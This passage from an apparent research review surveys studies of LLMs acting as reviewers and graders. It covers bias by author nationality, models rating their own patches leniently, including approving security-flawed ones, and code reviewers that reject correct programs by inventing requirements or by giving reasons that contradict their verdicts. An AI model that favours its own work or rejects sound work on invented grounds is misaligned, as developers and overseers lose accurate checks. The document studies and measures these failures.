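### The name on the text

An author's name or nationality can also shape what a reviewer expects from a draft. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 short statements on 24 topics, such as lockdowns and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions. One condition gave no source, and the other nine attributed the statement to a person, a person from France, China or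 the United States, an unnamed language model, or one of the four models by name.

With no source given, agreement averaged above 90%, whichever model had written the statements. Agreement fell in all four models when the same statements supposedly came from "a person from China". Deepseek Reasoner had the largest overall drop, at 6.18 points. On international politics, its agreement fell by 24.43 points, compared with 14.22 for Grok 2, 4.51 for Mistral and 2.64 for o3-mini. The result for Mistral was not statistically significant.

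Deepseek Reasoner gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence an agreement score of 85% when it was attributed to "a person", but 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. The score therefore reflected whether the statement fitted the author's expected views, rather than the merits of the argument. Deepseek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when they were attributed to Chinese authors, so such expectations don't always count against the same group.

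The experiment measured agreement, not grades, and a good marker can give high marks to an essay whose conclusion they reject. It is therefore stronger evidence that names affect how a model reads a text than that they affect the marks it gives. A later section covers authors' affiliations in reviews of scientific papers.

When told that they had written a statement, three of the models agreed with it less on average, and o3-mini agreed slightly more. Telling a model that it wrote a draft is a poor substitute for the real situation, in which the draft is part of the model's own earlier output.

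### A reviewer's own draft

A model that reviews its own draft in the conversation where it wrote it has the original request and the discussion in its context, as well as the draft. A 2024 survey by Li and colleagues of models used as reviewers lists a "refinement-aware" bias, in which scores vary with whether an answer is original, revised or accompanied by the conversation history.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models correct an error less often when it appears in their own output. The same wrong answer, such as "1 + 1 = 3", appeared either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The blind spot is the proportion of corrections lost in the second case:

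blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply / share corrected in the user's message)

For example, a model that corrects 80% of the errors in users' messages but only 28% of the same errors in its own replies has a blind spot of 65%.

The average blind spot was 64.5% for 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%, while reasoning models had small or even slightly negative ones. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge to correct the error but didn't do so.

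This is only indirect evidence about reviews, because nobody asked the models to check their replies. A model could stop after its own wrong answer but was expected to respond to a user's message. Every item also contained an error, so the test didn't penalise a model for objecting to correct work.

The models' natural errors also suggest a smaller benefit. When Tsui showed models errors they had made and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%, even when the errors appeared to come from someone else. They may have missed the rest because they didn't know the right answer.

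Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked explicitly for a review. Ten models took part in the study as a whole. In the test of code correctness, a model wrote a patch (a change to a program that is meant to fix a reported problem) and rated how correct it was. A test suite supplied the reference verdict. The researchers compared three formats:

- Fresh conversation: the patch appeared in a user's message, with no sign of who had written it.
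- Same reply: the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single answer.
- Next reply: the patch appeared as the model's previous answer, and the user then asked for a rating.

In a fresh conversation, the ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.89 when the rating came in the same reply as the patch and 0.92 when it came in the next reply. The reviewer became worse at telling the two apart because its ratings of failing patches rose much more than its ratings of working ones. In the experiment by Moon and colleagues, the comments mostly shifted the reviewer's decision threshold instead.

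In a separate test on patches with security flaws, one of the self-review formats made approval five times as likely. Merely stating who had written a patch usually changed the ratings by less than half a point out of ten. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason at greater length had no consistent effect on the bias.

Some models became harsher towards their own output in individual cases. But in simulations where a model handled emails and other computer tasks, extreme shifts towards leniency were five to ten times more common than extreme shifts towards harshness.

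The near-perfect score in fresh conversations suggests that the failing patches were fairly easy to recognise, and the tasks were much simpler than those in the long sessions in which coding systems often work. These limitations do not explain the difference between the formats, but they make it hard to predict how large the bias would be in practice.

A developer who tests the reviewer on a fixed set of patches written by others could easily miss the problem. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in both self-review formats. The test has to use drafts the reviewer has just written itself.

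### Approving an account and preferring a style

A model may also rate its own work highly because it favours its own style. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) examined six families of models and found this bias in self-refinement loops, in which a model criticises and then rewrites its own text. The texts became more fluent but did not necessarily improve as intended, for example by becoming better translations. Larger models showed less of this bias, and external feedback reduced it considerably.

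Khullar and colleagues found that the same patch got different ratings depending on where it appeared, so stylistic preference can't explain the difference. But stylistic preference may interact with self-attribution bias. That bias was strongest when a model rated its own work, so something in the text probably helps the model recognise it.

An experiment can measure the two biases separately. Let *g* be the average grade for a set of drafts, and compare the reviewer's own drafts with another author's drafts that have the same reference grades:

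style bias = *g*(own drafts, fresh conversation) − *g*(other drafts, fresh conversation)

context bias = *g*(own drafts, original conversation) − *g*(own drafts, fresh conversation)

The second quantity includes everything the conversation adds, such as the model's explanations and the draft's appearance in the model's own reply. Reviewing the draft in a fresh conversation removes this bias but not the preference for a familiar style. Using a different model as the reviewer should reduce that preference, though Khullar and colleagues cite research in which models also favoured output from related models.

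### Reviewing in a fresh conversation

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) compared reviews in the original conversation with reviews in a fresh one, on a more open-ended task. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 drafts (programs, technical documents and presentation scripts), and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then looked for errors under four conditions. In the table, F1 combines the share of findings that were planted errors with the share of planted errors that the reviewer found.

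| What the reviewer saw | Findings per draft | Findings that were planted errors | Planted errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only, in a fresh conversation | 4.5 | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Full conversation | 5.6 | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Draft and original request, in a fresh conversation | 4.3 | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Full conversation and a first review | 5.5 | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

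The first version of the paper reported that a fresh review was better than all three alternatives, but Song has since withdrawn part of this claim. The claim relied on the first of three runs. Most of the findings recorded for one run of the full-conversation condition also appeared word for word in the script that created the result files. Song couldn't confirm that they were unedited model output, so he excluded the run. Without it, the difference between a single review in a fresh conversation and one in the original conversation is not statistically significant (p = 0.26).

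The fresh review still did better than a second review in the original conversation (p = 0.004), although the language of the reviews also differed. *When Does a Second Model Help* (2026) describes another of Song's experiments, in which a second round of review increased false positives by 62%. If every finding leads to a revision, more rounds can mean more unnecessary changes to sound work.

These results don't fully agree with those of Khullar and colleagues, possibly because Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating while Song asked for a list of errors. A model may list a fault even in work it would approve overall. Song's experiment was also small and noisy, with the F1 score for the fresh review ranging from 23.7% to 37.2% between runs. A real error that Song hadn't planted would also have counted as a false positive.

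Anthropic's engineers also report that models overrate their own work, especially on subjective tasks such as design. InfoQ (2026) quotes Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic, who called separating the worker from the judge "a strong lever to address this issue". For web design, the reviewer graded design quality, originality, craft and functionality, and it examined the live pages instead of relying on the designer's description. The team calibrated the reviewer with scored examples.

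Anthropic's account is a useful description of working practice, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two roles, because the system also had explicit criteria, examples and a reviewer that could use the product. Separation alone was not enough, since the separate reviewer was too lenient at first.

### When the author's explanation helps

A reviewer needs to know what a draft is for, so a blind review that hides this can lead to false rejections. A program that ignores empty input may be faulty, or an earlier step may already have removed all empty input. A short essay may be incomplete, or the assignment may have asked for 200 words.

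A reviewer can be given the task without the drafter's account of the result. To review a program that sorts names, the reviewer needs the instruction "Sort these names and ignore blanks" but not the drafter's statement that "this program sorts the names correctly", which is the claim the reviewer is supposed to check. In the experiment by Moon and colleagues, the models needed the problem description to judge the programs, but the comment "correct code" did not help them.

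Even the original request does not always help the reviewer. In Song's experiment, the reviewer that saw the request alongside the draft scored lower than the one that saw only the draft, although the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.057). It also found fewer of the planted omissions (13% compared with 19%), where the request might be expected to help most. A reader could recognise most of the planted errors, such as wrong facts and contradictions, without knowing the request, so the result may not apply to drafts that fail to do what the client asked.

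Other explanations contain information that the assignment doesn't. For example, an author may have left out a check on purpose or used an unusual method because the usual one was too slow. A system can hide these explanations throughout the review or show them after the reviewer has given a first verdict.

Hiding the author's explanations throughout the review is simpler and keeps them from influencing the grade, but the reviewer will sometimes reject sound work over an objection the author could have answered. If the reviewer sees the explanation only after recording faults and a provisional grade, it still has to look for problems without being told there are none, and it can then use the explanation to reconsider particular criticisms. In the example of the program that ignores empty input, the reviewer would first record the missing check, then check whether the earlier step actually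 removes empty input.

The second stage brings back some of the risks that blind review avoids. If it takes place in the same conversation, the reviewer may defend its first verdict because that verdict is part of its output. It may also give in to the author's explanation, as models did when authors' rebuttals offered no new evidence. Using a fresh conversation for the second stage should make the reviewer less likely to defend the first verdict. The new reviewer would receive the draft, the recorded faults and the author's explanation, and would have to say for each fault what evidence supports the explanation. It should also be able to record new faults, because an explanation can reveal a misunderstanding that wasn't visible in the draft.

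Moon, Khullar, Song and their colleagues did not test this two-stage procedure, so it is reasonable to expect that it works better than hiding explanations, but this has not been measured. A fair test would use both sound and faulty drafts, with accurate explanations attached to some and inaccurate ones to others. If the second stage works, accurate explanations should reduce false rejections, and inaccurate ones should not increase false acceptances. If accurate and inaccurate explanations raise grades by about the same amount, the reviewer is merely accepting what authors tell it, and it would be better to hide the explanations.

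## Code reviewers that reject correct programs

A reviewer's verdicts can err in one direction even when it gets only a program and a task description, with no earlier score to follow and no author to please. The direction can depend on what else the prompt asks the reviewer to write. Jin and Chen (2026) tested this in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* with more than 700 small Python tasks from the public collections HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task had a written requirement, a correct program and a faulty version. Five models judged whether each program met its requirement, without running it.

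### Three ways to ask for a verdict

Jin and Chen used three prompts, each of which asked for more than the one before:

- Verdict only: the model answers yes or no.
- Verdict and reasons: the model answers, then briefly explains why the program does or does not meet the requirement.
- Verdict, reasons and repair: the model answers and, if the answer is no, explains the fault and writes a corrected program.

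The table gives the results on HumanEval. In each cell, the first figure is the share of correct programs that the model rejected, and the second is the share of faulty programs that it passed.

| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons | Verdict, reasons and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% / 2.4% | 58.5% / 0% | 73.2% / 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% / 2.4% | 34.1% / 1.2% | 36.0% / 0.6% |
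| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% / 8.5% | 23.2% / 7.3% | 34.1% / 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% / 6.7% | 31.1% / 14.6% | 48.8% / 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% / 17.1% | 86.6% / 6.7% | 84.1% / 6.1% |

All five models were harsh even with the shortest prompt, and longer prompts affected GPT-4o most. On MBPP, which supplied about 513 correct programs and as many faulty ones, GPT-4o passed 19 faulty programs and rejected 184 correct ones when it gave only a verdict. When it also had to give reasons, it passed no faulty programs but rejected about 380 correct ones. Asking for reasons therefore prevented 19 false acceptances and caused about 196 false rejections, which is worthwhile only if passing a faulty program does more than ten times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. Asking for a repair as well raised the false rejections to 451 and could not reduce false acceptances, which were already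 at zero.

Asking for reasons did not always make a model stricter. Mistral became more lenient on HumanEval, where it rejected slightly fewer correct programs and passed twice as many faulty ones. On MBPP, its false rejection rate fell from 60.9% to 47.8%. Gemini changed little on either collection. The full prompt, by contrast, made all five models reject more correct programs than the verdict-only prompt did.

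### Stricter without being more accurate

The formulas for discrimination and criterion show how the full prompt changed Gemini's reviews on HumanEval. H is the share of faulty programs that Gemini rejected, and F is the share of correct programs that it rejected.

With the verdict-only prompt, H = 0.9146 and F = 0.256:

z(H) = 1.37 and z(F) = −0.66

d′ = 1.37 + 0.66 = 2.03

c = −(1.37 − 0.66)/2 = −0.36

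With the full prompt, H = 0.9451 and F = 0.341:

z(H) = 1.60 and z(F) = −0.41

d′ = 1.60 + 0.41 = 2.01

c = −(1.60 − 0.41)/2 = −0.60

Gemini distinguished correct programs from faulty ones about equally well in both cases, but with the full prompt it rejected programs on weaker signs of a fault.

For Gemini, however, even the extra strictness may be due to chance. When Jin and Chen reran the full prompt for a later experiment, Gemini rejected 25.0% of correct HumanEval programs and passed 7.8% of faulty ones. These rates give a d′ of 2.09 and a *c* of −0.37, almost the same as with the verdict-only prompt. The increases on MBPP and QuixBugs also disappeared in the second run.

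The other four models were stricter with the full prompt in both runs. The clearest example is Mistral, whose criterion on HumanEval moved from −0.57 to −0.81 in the first run and −0.89 in the second, while its d′ fell from 1.86 to 1.69 and 1.79. Llama 3.1 8B became stricter and worse at telling correct programs from faulty ones, with d′ falling from 0.77 to 0.55 in the first run. GPT-4o rejected every faulty program under the longer prompts, so its d′ can't be calculated for them without a correction.

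The error rates also vary between studies. Jin and Chen (2025) found the same trend for GPT-4o on HumanEval in an earlier experiment, reported in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, but the model's false rejection rate started at 47.6% with the verdict-only prompt and reached 89.0% with the full prompt.

### The reasons behind the rejections

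Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 false rejections by the main reason the model gave. In 48.2% of them, the model claimed the program's logic was wrong or a step was missing, often without naming an input on which the program would fail. In another 14.1%, the model invented a requirement that was not in the description. It alleged a boundary error, such as a loop that stops one step too early, in 13.2% and misread the description in 11.7%. Complaints about speed, style or numerical precision were rare, so telling a reviewer to ignore those issues would probably prevent few of these rejections.

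The models' reasons did not always match their verdicts. GPT-4o checked every model's reasons against its verdicts, without judging the programs, and found 61 contradictions in its own reviews. In 93% of these, it had rejected a program while giving reasons that favoured acceptance. Gemini had 147 contradictions, and in 88% of them it had passed a program while describing a fault. Either kind of contradiction is a good reason to have a person look at the program, but a system that reads only the yes or no would miss both.

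When a model rightly rejected a faulty program, its explanation usually got the symptom right. GPT-4o's explanations matched the recorded symptom in 95% to 100% of cases, depending on the collection, but the recorded type of fault in only 58% to 71%. The symptom figures are less impressive than they look, because there were only a few symptom categories and one of them, "incorrect output", covers many faults.

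The second result may be too pessimistic. In one published example, a program that should count the digits of a number stops when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. The model pointed to that condition and said the loop should continue to 0, and a programmer could have fixed the program from that explanation. Its answer still counted as a mismatch because it described the fault as missing logic, while the label was for a wrong value.

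### How a request for faults can confirm itself

The prompts asked for the verdict first and the explanation afterwards. If the models followed that order, the written reasons can't have changed the verdict, and the instruction to give reasons must have influenced it before the model wrote any. The usual argument for asking a model to explain itself, that writing out the reasoning leads to a better answer, could therefore hardly apply here.

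Models may reject correct programs because a rejection is easier to justify than an acceptance. Justifying a rejection takes only one fault, while justifying an acceptance takes an argument that the program works for every input the requirement covers. A model that has to justify its answer may therefore lean towards rejection.

The full prompt adds a further push, because it describes in detail what to do if the program is faulty and gives no corresponding task for a correct one. A model may take this as a sign that it should find a fault. The process can then confirm the expectation that started it:

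1. The instructions make a fault seem likely, so the model reads an unusual line as a mistake.
2. The model can't run the program, so no result contradicts this reading.
3. After answering "no", the model has to produce a reason, and it presents the unusual line as a defect.
4. The model rewrites the line. If the new version works, the repair seems to prove that the old version was broken.

The fourth step matters most in a system that sends work back for revision. The author replaces a working line with another working line, the next review passes, and the reviewer appears from the record to have caught a bug. The reviewer's mistake stays hidden unless someone tests the original program.

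This account is an interpretation, because Jin and Chen changed the prompts and measured the verdicts but did not test the steps in between. They also suggest a simpler possibility, that the longer prompts imply different standards, such as best practice, so the models were answering a slightly different question. Both explanations fit the higher rejection rates, but neither explains why Mistral became more lenient when it had to give reasons.

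*Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) offers limited further support for the idea that models report more faults when asked to look for them. It had model judges assign error labels to machine-written code comments. The judges applied labels more often than human experts did, particularly the labels for overly generic comments and missing detail. They were more reliable when an error was explicit and easy to see. The study did not test the judges without the list of labels, so it can't show that the list caused the extra criticism.

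By contrast, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, asked for a rationale whatever the verdict and found that it made little difference. GPT-4-turbo's agreement with test results on Java programs had a kappa of 0.17 with a rationale and 0.16 without one. However, kappa can stay the same when a reviewer becomes stricter, so asking for a rationale could still have changed how strictly the model judged.

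In their 2025 study, Jin and Chen tested two prompts without the repair step. With the first, the model summarised what the program should do and what it actually does, then compared the two. GPT-4o's false rejections on HumanEval fell from 47.6% to 14.6%. With the second, the model listed the program's requirements and checked each one. This helped on HumanEval but increased GPT-4o's false rejections on MBPP from 36.3% to 51.7%. Jin and Chen tested both prompts only on correct programs, where a reviewer that accepted every program would get a perfect score, so the improvements could be due to leniency alone.

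### Running the program to test the criticism

A claim that a program fails is easy to test if someone can run it. Jin and Chen used the repair itself for this purpose. When a model rejected a program and supplied a corrected version, their system ran both versions on the collection's reference tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. It then treated the rejection in one of four ways:

- If both versions passed and behaved alike, the repair was unnecessary, and the system changed the verdict to acceptance.
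- If the original passed and the repair failed, the repair had broken a working program, and the system again accepted the original.
- If the original failed and the repair passed, the system kept the rejection.
- If both failed, the system went back to the reference tests alone and let the model reconsider up to twice. If the question was still unresolved, it kept the original verdict.

The average false rejection rate across the five models fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. False acceptances rose only slightly in most cases, such as from 0% to 1.8% for GPT-4o on HumanEval.

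Unlike the longer prompts, this procedure improved discrimination between correct and incorrect programs. On HumanEval, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's d′ rose from 2.18 to 3.23, and its criterion moved from −0.99 to −0.25, which means it became less harsh. Both changes occurred because the test results gave the model evidence that it had not gotten from the program's text.

The system had the reference tests, which the original task withheld from the reviewers, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would do with only the tests that a model writes for itself. This matters because a developer who already has good tests can run them on the program directly and has less need of a model's opinion on whether it works.

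Part of the before-and-after difference is also variation between runs. The procedure can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it can't reduce false acceptances, yet Gemini's fell from 7.8% to 6.4% on HumanEval. The drops in false rejections are too large and too consistent to be explained by this variation.

A developer without reference tests can still require the reviewer to support its objection by quoting the part of the requirement that the program breaks and giving an input, the output it expects and the program's actual output. Jin and Chen recommend this kind of evidence but did not test the effect of requiring it. The developer would also need to check the expected output, because a reviewer that has invented a requirement will invent an output to match.

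Newer reviewers that can run code often provide such evidence. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude 5.5 models reviewed patches, some of which looked plausible but were wrong. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch, 216 showed a specific input and its output, or a command and its result. Only 27 of the rejections were of patches that counted as correct. Of these 27, one described a defect that does not occur, 18 described a real defect that the project's official fix also had, and five described a real defect outside the scope of the reported issue.

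These false rejections have little in common with the unproven logic errors in Jin and Chen's experiment. The models and tasks differ too much to show that running the code caused the contrast. But most of the remaining disputes were about what the patch had to do, and running the code can't settle those alone.

### When the requirement is vague

If a requirement can be read two ways and the reference program follows one reading, a reviewer that prefers the other has a fair reason to reject the program. Jin and Chen acknowledge that their figures may include such cases.

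The collections they used are known to have this problem. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) notes that several tasks in HumanEval and MBPP have wrong tests, or ambiguous descriptions that penalise other reasonable readings. *MHPP* (2024) analysed errors that models made on MBPP and traced 10.59% of them to unclear descriptions and another 8.23% to missing constraints or incorrect tests. These percentages describe errors in writing programs, so they can't simply be subtracted from the rate of false rejections in a review.

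With the verdict-only prompt, all five models rejected a larger share of correct programs on MBPP than on HumanEval. Claude 4.5 Sonnet rejected 58.5% on MBPP and 26.2% on HumanEval. MBPP's vaguer descriptions may be part of the reason, although the two collections also differ in other ways.

Vague requirements can't explain why the rejection rate changed with the prompt, because the requirements and programs were the same each time. GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct HumanEval programs when the prompt asked only for a verdict, and that share rose by 47 percentage points when the prompt also asked for reasons and a repair. Vagueness and the prompt may work together, because a model that is looking for a fault can interpret a vague requirement in a way that makes the program fail.

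Newer collections have problems too. Crupi and colleagues checked CoderEval before using it and found that 20 of its 230 Java reference solutions and 39 of its 230 Python ones failed their own tests. For 26 other Java tasks, a function that did nothing useful passed. *TestJack* (2026) audited the newer DeepSWE collection and judged the prompts of 29 of its 113 tasks to be underspecified, meaning that they leave out at least one requirement that most models passing the task's tests ignore.

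When a requirement is ambiguous, a yes-or-no verdict forces the reviewer to guess. A third answer, "the requirement is unclear", would let it send a question to the author without failing the program. A tester would need to check how often the reviewer gave that answer, because a model could also give it when the requirement is clear but the program is hard to judge.

### Reviewers that approve wrong feedback

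In another programming study, model reviewers had the opposite fault. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used an existing dataset of 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students wrote for 69 assignments. Fourteen models each corrected the programs and wrote comments to help the students find their mistakes. The same models then judged every comment as valid or invalid.

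Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models. A comment was invalid if its advice was wrong or if it referred to code that wasn't in the student's program. About 92% of the comments were valid.

Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. A judge with exactly those rates would have a d′ of 1.08 and a criterion of +1.21, which is very lenient. Its overall accuracy would be about 91%, slightly worse than accepting every comment. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones. Its d′ was 1.07 and its criterion was +0.45, so it was stricter than the hypothetical judge but no better at telling valid comments from invalid ones.

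Jain and colleagues call this pattern "agreeableness bias". The name describes the two error rates and doesn't imply that the judges were trying to please anyone.

As a remedy, they tested a minority veto, in which a comment counts as invalid if at least four of the 14 judges say so. This caught 30.9% of invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of valid ones. No voting threshold could have caught every invalid comment, because more than a quarter of them got past all 14 judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a similar limit on majority voting among model judges, whose errors are not independent. The veto's threshold was also chosen using the human labels, so a developer would need some labelled comments to set one.

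Their second remedy corrects the total and leaves the individual verdicts alone. Let *g* be the true share of valid comments, *a* the share of valid comments that a judge accepts, and *r* the share of invalid ones that it catches. The share of all comments that the judge passes is then

*P* = *g* · *a* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *r*), so *g* = (*P* + *r* − 1) / (*a* + *r* − 1)

If a judge with *a* = 0.96 and *r* = 0.25 passes 93% of a model's comments, the formula gives a true share of about 86%. If the judge passed 94%, it would give about 90%, so a one-point error in *P* becomes an error of almost five points in *g*. Jain and colleagues reduced this problem by fitting the rates of all 14 judges together and anchoring them to human labels. With labels for five of the commenting models, the largest error in estimating the share for the sixth averaged 1.2 points. The method assumes that a judge's error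 rates stay the same whichever model wrote the comments. A school can use it to estimate how reliable a feedback system is, but not to identify which comments will mislead a student.

### Why the errors go in opposite directions

Differences between models are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because both studies included GPT-4o. The same model can also be lenient on one set of programs and harsh on another. In the experiment by Crupi and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo passed 50% of the wrong Java programs and rejected 28% of the correct ones (criterion +0.29). With the same prompt, it passed 35% of the wrong Python programs and rejected 54% of the correct ones (criterion −0.24).

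More importantly, acceptance meant different things in the two studies. Jin and Chen's reviewers judged a program, so rejecting it meant classifying it as faulty. Jain and colleagues' judges assessed a comment about a program, so accepting the comment usually meant treating the fault it described as real. A model that too readily treats alleged faults as real would reject correct programs in the first study and approve mistaken criticism in the second, so one tendency could produce both error patterns even though they look like opposites.

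The prompt in the feedback study also favoured acceptance. It attributed the comments to a teaching assistant and included the assistant's corrected program and the results of failing tests. The judges were therefore given evidence that the student's program was faulty and an apparently authoritative explanation of why. The worked example also showed a comment judged valid. The prompt did warn that the comments might be invalid, but the other cues resemble the assurances described in the previous section, which made reviewers more lenient.

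The two studies also differed in how much of the work was sound. Half of the programs in Jin and Chen's experiment were correct, while 92% of the comments in the other study were valid. This doesn't change the error rates by itself, since each rate is calculated from only sound or only faulty items. It could matter if the judges expected most comments to be valid, but neither study measured their expectations.

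Models' readiness to believe that code is faulty can't explain every result. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026), 14 models judged whether programs had specific properties, such as always finishing. In one representative run, they missed 1,069 violations and wrongly reported 148. The most common failure was overlooking the inputs or paths that caused the violation. To find a violation, a model had to work out how the program could break a precisely stated rule, so inventing a requirement would not have helped. These counts don't give the two error rates, but they show that models can also miss many faults when they judge code directly.

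An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same models correct and faulty programs, each with a comment that the program has a fault or that it has none. Some prompts would attribute the comment to a teaching assistant and others would not. If the models mainly tend to accept claims of a fault, they should accept false criticism of correct programs more often than false reassurance about faulty ones. If they mainly defer to the source, they should accept both kinds of comment more often when the prompt names the teaching assistant.

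A remedy for one kind of reviewer error can do damage if the reviewer makes the other kind, so a developer needs to know which kind it makes. A veto helped with the student feedback because the judges were too lenient. If any one of Jin and Chen's five reviewers could veto a program, and their errors were independent, only about 11% of the correct HumanEval programs would pass, even with the verdict-only prompt. The share would be higher if their errors overlapped, but it could not exceed the 42.7% passed by the harshest reviewer, Llama 3.1 8B.

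## Essay graders that differ in severity

Essays have no equivalent of the test suite that can show a code reviewer has rejected a working program. The usual check is whether a model's grades correlate with human grades, but they can correlate well even if they are all far too low. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured severity directly. Twelve models graded a total of 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English, each at least three times. The prompts included a rubric and an essay, but no author's remark, earlier score or description of the work that could sway the grade.

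The audit is a single-author preprint by Sunkavalli, an independent researcher who set the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting any grades. This leaves less room to pick convenient results afterwards, but no outside body confirmed the date.

### Twelve graders, the same essays

The main test used 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national exam for school leavers. The rubric covers five skills, each worth 0 to 200 points in steps of 40, for a total of 1,000. The table shows how far each model's grades were from the human grades on average, and the correlation between the two (1 is a perfect straight-line relation, 0 is none).

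| Model | Average difference from human grades | Correlation with human grades |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
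| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The most lenient and the harshest model are 219 points apart, more than a full step on each of the five skills, but their correlations with the human grades are almost the same.

The human grades are an unreliable reference because they come from websites that correct practice essays, with one grade per essay and no record of who gave it. If those sites mark generously, the models look harsher than they are. The gap between models doesn't depend on this, because a different reference would move all 12 by the same amount. The claim that Sonnet 4.6 is harsher than Llama 3.3 is therefore much safer than the claim that Sonnet 4.6 is too harsh.

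### Why correlation misses severity

Suppose a person and three models grade five essays, and the pass mark is 600.

| Essay | Human | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 500 | 300 | 560 |
| 2 | 500 | 460 | 260 | 540 |
| 3 | 600 | 640 | 440 | 630 |
| 4 | 700 | 700 | 500 | 660 |
| 5 | 800 | 800 | 600 | 710 |
| Average | 600 | 620 | 420 | 620 |
| Correlation with human | | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

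Model B gives every essay 200 points less than model A. It fails two essays that the person passed, yet its correlation is identical. Correlation compares each grade with that grader's own average, so a constant added to every grade cancels out. So does any positive multiplier:

corr(*h*, *a* · *g* + *b*) = corr(*h*, *g*) for *a* > 0

Here *h* is the human grade and *g* is the model's. Model C shows the effect of the multiplier. Its grades have the same average as A's but are half as far apart, so it grades the weakest essay much too high and takes 90 points off the best one. A developer who picks a grader by correlation can't distinguish these three models.

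### A comparison with trained raters

The English essays came from ASAP, a public collection from 2012 in which two trained people graded every essay. Sunkavalli used 350 essays from each of four sets. Only 11 models graded them, because the provider had cut off access to Sonnet 4 by then.

All 11 models were harsher than the human raters on all four sets. Averaged over the sets, their grades were too low by 11.6% (Nova 2 Lite) to 31.4% (Haiku 4.5) of the score range. The gap between the harshest and the most lenient model was 15% to 33% of the range, depending on the set. The two trained raters differed by about 1%.

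That comparison favors the human raters, because the gap between the highest and lowest graders tends to grow with the number of graders. Sunkavalli therefore also compared standard deviations, and the models' was 8 to 15 times the raters'. A standard deviation estimated from two people is very rough, but the models' was larger in all four sets. The raters had also trained for the task, while the models had only a written guide. Teachers without that training might well differ by more than 1%.

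How models rank in severity also depends on the wording of the rubric, at least in English. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubrics, about 94% of pairs of models kept their order in Portuguese (Kendall's τ = 0.89) and about 78% did in English (τ = 0.56). The spread in severity changed less. On one English set, it was 33% of the score range with the original wording and 26% with the paraphrase.

### The same model on different exams

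A model can grade harshly on one exam and leniently on another. Llama 3.3 was the only lenient grader in Portuguese and one of the harsh ones in English. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar change between two university exams, one on computer vision (570 students) and one on machine learning (1,038 students). Two people had graded each student's work. On a sample of the vision exam, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 19.8 points out of 35, compared with 25.3 for the human graders. On the machine-learning exam, marked out of about 65, it averaged 40.5, compared with 30.9 for the human graders.

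Some models had little bias to correct. On the vision exam, Gemini 3 Flash differed from the average of two human graders by a mean of 1.64 points and was neither harsher nor more lenient overall, while the two graders differed from each other by 2.61. This comparison favours the model because the average of two graders is less noisy than either one, but the model also did better in a fairer test against each grader separately. The exam asked for code, and the prompt included a reference solution, which essays don't have. Without the solution, a cheaper Gemini model went from slightly too harsh (−1.78) to too lenient (+3.30).

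The best comparison for essays comes from a national trial exam in Estonia, where two assessors graded each text out of 27. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, found that GPT-4.1 was lenient by 1.71 points in year 9 and by 4.68 in year 12. In year 9, Gemini 1.5 Pro was harsh by 3.66 points and o4-mini showed no average bias.

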